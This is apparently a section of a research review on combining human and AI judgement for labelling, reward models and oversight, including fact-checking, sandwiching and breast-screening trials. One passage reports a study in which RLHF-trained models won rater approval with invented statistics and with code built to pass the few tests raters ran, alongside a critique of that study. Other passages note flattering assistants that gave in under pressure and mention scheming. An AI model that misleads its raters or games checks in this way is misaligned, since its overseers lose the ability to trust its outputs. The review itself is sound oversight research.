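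The best mix of labels produced reward models that scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on human labels alone or AI labels alone. On MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels was enough to outperform the fully human dataset. The method also generalized to unseen preference datasets and base models.

RewardBench is a favourable test, however, because the regression selects mixes by their predicted score on it. On other benchmarks, where the reward model picked the best of several answers, mixing still gave a gain of 2–3%, which is better evidence of what a developer could expect.

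Prompts of moderate safety concern or moderate complexity gained most from human labels. The blog post suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, while very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the AI judge. This fits the deferral rule. The AI judge makes few errors on simple prompts and people make many on very complex ones, so asking a person is most worthwhile in between. This is also a reason not to send crowdworkers whatever looks hardest. The boundaries will have moved since GPT-4 supplied the AI labels, because a stronger judge can handle more complex prompts. Expert raters would move them in the other direction.

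### When the last judge is also a model

An AI judge can also pass a case to another AI instead of a person. A reward model scores quickly, while a reasoning model writes a long analysis before its verdict, which is usually too slow for every comparison during training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send only some comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model.

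Like BALD, their method separates unfamiliar comparisons from close ones. Their reward model predicts how far one answer leads the other and separately measures how much the pair differs from its training data. Only the second number determines whether the pair is sent to DeepSeek-R1, because a stronger judge cannot remove a disagreement between people.

The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect small content errors without being misled by style. Random routing sent the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

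| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Unfamiliar pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the unfamiliar pairs, but on RewardBench the method was still more accurate than random routing for the same computing time. It reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random routing reached 88.2% in 361 seconds.

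The benefits for the chatbot were smaller. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the combined judge and measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The model won 28.1% of comparisons without deferral, 29.8% when the 18% most unfamiliar pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, and 28.5% when a similar number of random pairs did. Sending a random 6% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 26.5%, which is worse than no deferral, so differences of a point or two may be largely chance.

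A system like this saves computing time, but nothing corrects the last judge's mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on 21% of the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench. On the ordinary chat questions in RewardBench, it scored slightly lower than the reward model (95.5% against 95.8%), though the two together reached 98.3%. The combination can beat both judges because they make different mistakes. For the same reason, when deciding whether to pass a case on, the second judge's chance of being wrong matters as much as the first judge's doubt.

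Passing a case on does not help when the two judges make the same mistake, as AI judges often do. A model also cannot supply new information about what people currently want. In this experiment, people provided about 7,000 preference labels for the reward model before the chatbot's training began, and AI judges also scored the finished chatbots. A drift away from human preferences could therefore go unnoticed.

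Xu and colleagues suggested having people label the most uncertain cases and adding those labels to the training data, but did not test this. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, a small model answers first, a larger one takes over if the small one's confidence is low, and a human expert gets the cases on which the larger one is still unsure. The system also uses human feedback to adjust the rules for passing cases on as their difficulty changes. On general and medical exam questions, it was usually more accurate than a single model and cost less. Such questions have known answers, though, which makes it much easier to tell whether the right cases reached the expert.

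### Repairing a reward with written feedback

An expert who reviews a case can give written criticism as well as a verdict. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether such criticism could repair a faulty reward, using a stronger model in place of a human expert. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 assessed short stories by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 assessed Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for AI safety research experiments.

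The expert was too expensive to assess every output, so the small model also routinely graded the kind of work it produced. At first, training on the grader's scores also raised the scores the expert gave. Within a few hundred steps, the expert's scores were falling while the grader's were still rising. Ye and Benton then collected new written assessments from the expert, updated the grader and continued training, repeating this cycle several times.

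The benchmark was training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. This training raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. The table gives the share of this improvement achieved by methods that needed fewer expert assessments.

| How the grader learned | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| No repair, stopped at its best point | 8% | 39% |
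| New grading instructions based on the feedback | 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the written assessments | about 80%, with 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Fine-tuning achieved the full improvement for stories too, with a third as many assessments. New instructions helped the weaker grader but not Haiku 4.5, which was already fairly good.

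The written reasoning was an important part of the feedback. When Ye and Benton trained the story grader on the same number of expert scores without the reasoning, the expert's scores began to fall within 200 steps after every update. Training on the reasoning alone worked as well as training on both. A score of 60 gives little information about why a story is weak, while a paragraph about its flat dialogue also applies to other stories.

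By default, they picked the cases for feedback at random. They also tried choosing the outputs on which ten repeated grades varied most, and those on which the grader and the expert disagreed most. Neither did better than random selection. Two sets of instructions based on the same cases differed more in quality than the selection methods did on average. The test covered only written instructions and examples, which could draw on just five to ten cases from a pool of about 100, so the result may not hold for a grader that learns from thousands of cases.

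Ye and Benton based each set of instructions on ten expert assessments, but used 800 or more to find out which of several candidates matched the expert best. Each check for falling scores took another 100. A developer who budgets only for the corrections would therefore badly underestimate the expert time needed.

Even the version of fine-tuning that needed less feedback used 3,000 assessments at the start and 1,500 in each later round. If a human expert took 15 minutes to read and criticise a 1,000-word text, that would be 750 hours of work, followed by 375 hours per round. The simulated expert did not tire and its preferences stayed much the same throughout, though its scores for the same story still varied by four or five points out of 100. Ye and Benton studied only two tasks, with one or two runs per method. The results are good evidence that written feedback carries more information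 than scores, but it is unknown how much of the saving would remain with human experts, who disagree with each other and write less.

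## Experiments with live human raters

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well paid raters judge cases where an AI judge is unsure. The raters checked facts in a chatbot's replies, a task with right and wrong answers. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024.

The raters came from Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, and had no training as fact-checkers beyond a short tutorial. They could search the web. The first round had 475 raters, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. The gold label for a sentence was the majority verdict of three other people from a pool trained in fact-checking.

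The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned on human-written fact-checks. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence, and about 33 of those runs were valid. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed, so if 20 of 33 agreed, its confidence was 61%. People decided the verdict for every sentence where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower.

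| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of the people who rated the sentence | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with a majority of people on its least confident cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown search results and quoted evidence | 91.3% |

People judged only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On these, the majority of raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The raters' 30 additional correct verdicts account for the whole rise in overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When raters also saw the evidence, their majority was right on 84.5% of the 280, or 67 more sentences than the AI, which raises overall accuracy by 3.5 points over the AI alone.

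The 280 sentences the AI was unsure about were harder than average for people too. On the other 1,638, the implied accuracy was about 82% for the majority of raters and 92% for the AI. But the AI's accuracy fell three times as far as the raters' on the doubtful cases, which made it worthwhile to ask people about them.

At the first round's average pace of 25 ratings an hour, the 280 sentences took about 60 hours of work, or two hours for each extra correct verdict.

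### Evidence without a verdict

In the next round, Jain and colleagues asked what help people should get on these cases. They split their raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. The table compares the accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | All cases | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
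|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure in the row follows from the other two. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning tended to accept them, which raised their accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong. Since the AI was wrong on two fifths of these sentences, the losses offset most of the gain. This is over-reliance, which Jain and colleagues measure as the drop in accuracy, compared with unassisted raters, on the cases the AI got wrong.

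Quotations did not have this drawback. A rater who sees only quotations still has to work out whether they support the sentence, and a quotation can be accurate and relevant even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. When the AI gives a verdict and an argument, the rater can only look for mistakes. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7%), so the benefit seems to have come from the AI's choice of passages.

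The best form of help therefore depends on which cases people get. If the effects in the table stayed the same on a set where the AI was right 90% of the time, showing the verdict would add about 12 points and showing only quotations would add about 7. But the doubtful cases sent to people are the ones where a verdict is most likely to mislead them, so a developer who tested an assistant on typical cases could easily choose the wrong form of help.

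One group saw two complete AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. They did not over-rely on the AI, but their accuracy was 64.9%, no better than that of people without help. Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as anything the other groups read. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

Over-reliance is the better supported of the two main findings. It was large, and it appeared again when the researchers offered a bonus that doubled the hourly pay of anyone who was right at least 80% of the time. The benefit of quotations is less certain because it was the only significant improvement among nine comparisons (p = 0.023). If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, there would still be about a one in five chance of at least one result that strong. With the bonus, raters scored 72.4% with quotations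 and 68.9% without help, a difference that could well be due to chance.

### Practised raters

The researchers later ran a third round with people from the same pool, many of whom now had practice in fact-checking. Individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1% on the 280 doubtful sentences. Combining the AI with a majority of unassisted people now gave an accuracy of 90.3%.

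Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the combined accuracy with them was 90.5%. Showing everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, even though raters were told that the AI was unsure. Deferring to the AI could reduce these raters' accuracy more because their own judgement was now much better than the AI's on these cases.

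This round also casts doubt on the 91.3% in the first table. The condition that produced it was open to previous participants, so some of its raters had practice, while the 89.3% came from newcomers. Practised raters reached 90.3% without any help and with fewer ratings per sentence, so much of the difference between the first two figures may come from practice rather than evidence.

Another weakness is that Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on the same 1,918 sentences they used to measure accuracy. Picking the best of many thresholds makes a gain look larger than it would be on new data. Some of the gain is probably real, because a range of thresholds below 74% beat the AI alone, and 62% worked again with the third round's fresh human ratings. But nobody tested the threshold on new sentences. Setting it on separate calibration cases, as Jung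 and colleagues do, would have avoided this problem.

The AI rater is also about two years old. A current one would make fewer errors, and people might no longer do better than the AI on cases where its confidence is low.

### Why teams of people and AI often disappoint

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

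The team beat both people and the AI working alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the collection used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. People scored 81% at recognising birds, compared with 73% for the AI and 90% for the team. They scored 55% at detecting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the team. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

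In more than 95% of the systems covered by the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision on every case after seeing the AI's advice. Jain and colleagues got similar results when they used people that way, as people who rated all the sentences did not outperform the AI even with help. Leaving 85% of the sentences to the AI left people with the remaining 15%, which they judged better than the AI did. The meta-analysis found that human-AI teams succeed when people are better than the AI at the task.

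A newer analysis of generative AI, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies. Its October 2026 run drew 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35), though only 171 results included a test of the AI alone. Teams did relatively better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. This fits the DeepMind result, but it is a correlation across very different studies. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

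The earlier analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the later one found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Both results are compatible with the harm that Jain and colleagues found. An explanation that makes people follow the AI more closely will help wherever the AI is usually right, and most experiments do not single out the cases where its confidence is low.

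### Raters who know less than the system

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching for questions that raters cannot settle even with time and a search engine. It uses a task on which the model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts then grade the results. If a method works here, it might also work when no expert is available.

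Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2022 with an early Anthropic chatbot. People answered multiple-choice questions from specialised exams, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to consult. They could question the chatbot however they liked.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
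| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimate for experts or people without a time limit | 90% | 94% |

These results encouraged further research, but the test was easier than real oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. The results for each task came from only four people, after the researchers removed one unusually good participant from each group. Participants also accepted false claims that sounded plausible. When their combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

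*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the design, with people who lack software expertise directing a model to write a product's requirements.

The gains may also have come from copying the chatbot rather than questioning it well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the 2022 data and found that, on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the chatbot. By a rough calculation, someone who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score 55%. If they instead copied a chatbot that is right 57% of the time, its accuracy when simply asked, they would score 74%. Both figures are close to the actual scores, and the strategy involves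 no checking of the chatbot.

Combining a person's knowledge with a chatbot's stops helping once the chatbot has all the knowledge the person has. Recchia and colleagues therefore asked 192 people about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, because few participants would know anything about these subjects. Each person answered four two-option questions, and the chatbot's initial answer was right on three of them. People scored 55% before talking to the chatbot and 71% afterwards, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its initial answer every time.

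When the chatbot was wrong, people reached the right answer in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of these, the chatbot had changed to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in its responses or pieced the answer together from the information it gave. So some people can detect errors in a subject they don't know, but in this experiment they lost more right answers by rejecting the chatbot when it was right than they gained by rejecting it when it was wrong.

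Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. In a second study, people researched a model's long answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Full debates may do better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges heard debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Their accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this is not evidence that the benefit carries over (p = 1.0).

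### Training a model to be convincing

In all these experiments the model stayed fixed while people judged it. When people's verdicts also train the model, it can earn approval by being right or by being persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured which of these happened in two tasks.

In the first experiment, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The researchers trained one version with a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments and another with a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. In the second experiment, a model wrote programs. A pilot had shown that human raters usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. People then judged answers from before and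 after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Rater errors | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

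The models' true accuracy barely changed. After training, the story model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments, and the programming model produced code that was harder to read but passed the tests raters tried. Raters spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

Other researchers took these results as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, examined the code and found that the training was far from ordinary. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions no longer had an answer in the text. The reward models did not receive the story, so they could only reward arguments for sounding right.

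They then repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model, full stories and step-by-step reasoning. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but truncated the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings, the other story experiment or the programming experiment, where truncation affected about a third of the problems. Wen and colleagues told them that the limits were deliberate because real raters also lack time to read everything.

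The criticism of the original claim seems right, because the experiment is poor evidence that training on human feedback misleads raters when the model can find the answer and the reward model can recognise it. But the experiment is still a useful test of what happens when neither is true. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and a reward model trained by raters who cannot judge drug doses is in much the same position as one that was never given the story. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products that learned from their users' ratings.

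People can rate a more accurate assistant lower than a less accurate one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four assistants by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the assistant told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most flattering one 9%. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy with one of the four or got its comments on emails they had drafted. These participants rated the accurate assistant less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary version.

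Those raters were judging an assistant's manner on tasks with few factual answers, so they were not choosing falsehood over truth. The experiment also did not train any model. But a developer who trained on such ratings would reward the assistants that gave in under pressure.

### Errors the AI makes with confidence

A persuasive wrong answer does the most damage when nobody is asked to check it. In the DeepMind study, the AI rater made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences it kept rather than passed to human raters. Even if the humans had judged all 280 doubtful sentences correctly, accuracy would have risen only to 93.5%. The best accuracy achieved was 91.3%, and about three quarters of the remaining errors were ones the AI rater had made confidently.

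This happens because the scheme measures confidence by repeating a rating, which reveals only the errors that vary from run to run. If the model has learned a falsehood or relies on a misleading source, it will give the same wrong verdict nearly every time, and its ratings will look as consistent as if they were correct.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied consistent errors on trivia and science questions, counting an error as consistent if 15 further samples all repeated the model's wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. They also tested how well confidence measures separate wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A measure based on agreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and only 0.36 to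 0.54 on consistent ones. The models tested are now old, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for today's systems. If it does, better models will send people fewer cases, and a growing share of their errors will go unreviewed.

A second model can help detect errors that one model makes consistently. On the questions where one model made a consistent error, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. When Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal states of two models instead of one, its scores on consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. AI judges that choose between two or three labels probably share more errors than this, as the panel of nine judges did, because they have fewer possible wrong answers.

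The other remedy is for people to check a random sample of the cases the AI kept, but ordinary raters would struggle with this. Suppose they check 200 of the 1,638 sentences the AI was confident about in the DeepMind study, and the AI is wrong on about 15 of them. If the raters are right 82% of the time whether or not the AI is, they will object to about 13 of those 15 and also to about 33 sentences that the AI got right. Someone more reliable would then have to decide which objections are right.

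### When gold labels run out

Every accuracy figure in these experiments depends on gold labels from a source more reliable than the raters. The DeepMind study used trained fact-checkers, the exam questions came with answers, and the programs had full sets of tests. As AI systems improve, fewer people are reliable enough to provide gold labels, and the remaining mistakes in those labels matter more.

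Suppose trained checkers are right on 95% of true-or-false questions and an AI on 99%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 6% of questions, and the checkers will be wrong in five out of six of those disagreements. An AI that had learned to copy the checkers' mistakes would score 100% against their labels, higher than the 95% a perfect AI would score.

The same problem could affect a small gain like the 1.6 points in the DeepMind study. The people who made its gold labels searched the web, as the ordinary raters did. If both groups made some of the same mistakes, the raters would appear to correct the AI in cases where it was right. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the gold labels and found them very accurate, but they expect this kind of research to become harder as expert labels become harder to get. They also point out that some subjects, such as moral reasoning,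 may already have no good source of gold labels. Preferences are a partial exception because people are the source of the right answer, though they can misjudge what they want.

Researchers can sometimes create test cases with a known answer. *Tampered ML* (2026) takes proposals for machine-learning research and inserts one serious flaw into each, so the original is known to be better than the altered copy. Leading models missed many of the flaws, and their choices also depended on which proposal came first. The paper describes its accuracy figures as optimistic, because a real proposal may have several interacting weaknesses and has no sound version to compare it with.

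Experts can also help evaluate an AI without knowing the correct answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions too broad for any single expert, where each expert may still be able to rule out an answer in their own field. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the AI is wrong, it will have picked that option a third of the time, so its error rate is three times the share of questions on which it chose the ruled-out option. If that share is 4%, the estimated error rate is 12%. This method needs more labels than ordinary grading for the same precision, and the experts must be right about what they exclude.

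Neither method covers judgements on which experts differ. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is scheming, that is, secretly pursuing its own goals. Most proposals for overseeing very capable systems break a hard question into easier ones for people to answer, and assume that one person can answer each of these correctly. Some of the easier questions will probably still require judgements like the one about scheming. A mistake about a single experiment can then undermine every safety assessment that cites it.

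## Evidence from systems in use

In breast-cancer screening, later results often show whether a scan was read correctly. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious area is cancer, and a cancer diagnosed before a woman's next screening may have been missed at the last one. These results provide a check on the radiologists as well as the AI, so nobody has to assume that the experts are right. Screening has also produced the strongest field test of using an AI's score to decide which cases get more expert attention.

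### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan, although many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in south-west Sweden, tested whether most scans need only one. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 105,934 women, randomly assigned to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, the AI system Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

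The radiologists could see the score. For scans that scored 8 or more, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas after reading the scan without them. They were instructed to call back any woman whose scan was among the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists in both groups could refer a difficult scan to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

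The score measures the risk of cancer, not the system's uncertainty, but in screening both are highest for much the same scans. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. At that rate, only about 8% of the high-scoring scans in MASAI would have led to a cancer diagnosis. Even the riskiest group is mostly healthy, so the highest-scoring scans are also the ones whose outcome is least certain.

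### Cancers found and cancers missed

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the trial's final figures for cancers that appeared between screenings. The table combines these figures with the earlier results from Hernström and colleagues.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
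| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The number of readings fell by 44%. It could not have fallen much further, because every scan still had one reader.

The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported reading led to at most 20% more cancers between screenings. It narrowly met this aim. The rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", which is more than the trial established. The safer conclusion is that radiologists did little more than half the reading without missing many more cancers, and may have missed fewer.

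Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group. The rates in the table imply that only about 11 fewer cancers then appeared between screenings, about 82 compared with 93. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped those women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm.

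An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, interprets the finding as a sign of real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues also found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers of the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. These results are encouraging, but the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so it is still unclear whether detecting the extra cancers benefits patients.

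Many cancers that appear between screenings are hard cases that nobody involved can judge. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20–30% of these cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous scan. For many of the rest, a second radiologist would not have helped, and only another kind of imaging might have found them.

### Why the AI's advice did not backfire

MASAI both reduced the number of readers for most scans and showed radiologists the AI's scores and marks. Removing a second reader saves work but is unlikely to reveal more cancers, so the scores and marks probably account for the increase in cancers found. A third group, in which the AI set the number of readers but radiologists never saw its output, would have tested routing on its own.

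In the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, raters who saw the AI's verdict on cases it was unsure about repeated its mistakes. MASAI's overall results show no comparable harm. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something a person can easily check, such as a marked area on a scan, though no study has tested this explanation. The radiologists also formed a view before they saw the marks, and they were willing to disagree with the system, calling back only 38.9% of the women whose scans it had placed in the highest-risk group.

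The danger is greater when the AI misses a cancer. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without its help and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. But MASAI's single readers worked under similar conditions, since they knew the system had given the scan a lower score. In the earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 55% of the cancers that appeared between screenings had scored below 10.

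Experts may also lose skill when they work with AI. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who looked for precancerous growths in the bowel. They found growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. A change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of this fall. If the doctors did lose skill, that matters for any scheme that relies on experts to catch what the machine misses.

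### From scans to chatbots

MASAI is good evidence that a machine's score can direct scarce expert time. A radiologist read every scan, so the trial did not test whether a machine can decide cases alone. Chatbot developers, by contrast, have to leave nearly all outputs to the automated judge. Training on the judge's scores also changes the chatbot's answers, whereas a risk score does not change a tumour.

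The use of later outcomes is easier to apply to AI oversight. Some of the work that AI systems do can be checked this way, as when a program fails in use or a forecast turns out wrong. But no later outcome will show which of two answers about eating meat is better. Outcomes can also come too late. The researchers had to follow each woman for at least two years, and a chatbot may go through several versions in that time.

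Somebody also has to collect the outcomes. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers compared its warnings with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses had been checking its alerts, but they saw one patient at a time and could not tell how often it was wrong overall.

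### Replacing 100,000 crowd labels

Google has to find unsafe advertisements among a very large number of harmless ones, and its rules change as new kinds of abuse appear. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how the company trains language models for this work with a few hundred expert labels. The procedure is a form of active learning:

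1. A language model receives a description of the ads to look for, such as clickbait, and labels a large pool of ads as clickbait or harmless.
2. An algorithm groups similar ads into clusters, separately for each label. If a clickbait cluster overlaps with a harmless one, the model is probably confused about the ads in both.
3. Within each overlap, the algorithm finds pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels. If there are too many for the budget, it gives priority to pairs that cover more of the pool.
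4. Experts judge these ads. Some of their labels go into training the model, and the rest measure how well it agrees with them.
5. The cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

Krause and Chang compared this with training on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. They used two small versions of Google's Gemini model and two tasks, one simpler than the other. The curated training sets contained 250 to 450 ads. The table shows each model's agreement with experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

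| Model and task | Crowd labels | Selected expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, simpler task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, simpler task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

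kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts each mark 40% of ads as clickbait. They would agree on 52% of ads by chance, so a kappa of 0.81 means they agree on 91%. If the larger model also marks 40% of ads as clickbait, its agreement with the experts on the simpler task rose from 69% to 79%.

The smaller model matched its earlier performance with far fewer labels but did not improve. The larger model stopped improving well short of the experts, despite further rounds of labelling. The remaining errors may therefore be cases that models of this size cannot learn, like the photograph questions on which active learning failed in earlier experiments. These tests reduced the training data by a factor of about 220 to 400. The figure of 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no accuracy figures.

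### Better labels or better selection

Krause and Chang changed the labellers and the selection of ads together, so their results cannot show how much each change contributed. On the ads that experts judged, the crowd's agreement with the experts was only 0.59 for the simpler task and 0.41 for the harder one, so better labels alone might have helped a good deal. The mix of ads also changed, from about 5% unsafe in the crowd-labelled set to about 40% in the curated sets. To separate these effects, Google would also have had to have experts label randomly chosen ads and crowdworkers label the selected ones.

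Some form of selection was surely necessary, because fewer than 1% of the ads in Google's traffic are clickbait and a random sample of 400 would contain fewer than four on average. Academic tests in which active learning barely beat random selection often used pools where the interesting cases were much more common.

The test also favoured the new method. Krause and Chang measured both kinds of model on ads that their own procedure had selected, and these ads resembled the new training set far more than the old one. A model can improve on such borderline ads without improving as much on ordinary traffic. The procedure can also miss errors, because it looks for similar ads that the model has given opposite labels. If the model labels every ad in a new family of scams as harmless, the procedure will find no contradiction and none of those ads will reach an expert.

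In Krause and Chang's experience, expert labels reliably outperform crowd labels only when agreement between the experts exceeds a kappa of about 0.8. This limit is approximate, since the larger model improved on the harder task with labels at 0.78. But with so few examples, each inconsistent label does more damage.

This condition limits the method to cases that are hard because the model has not learned them. The method works for advertising partly because Google writes the policy, so experts who apply it consistently come close to defining the right answer. No one has that authority over how a chatbot should discuss eating meat. Experts on that subject might always disagree, and if developers trained them until they agreed, their labels would reflect the training.

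### An AI judge at the scale of a search engine

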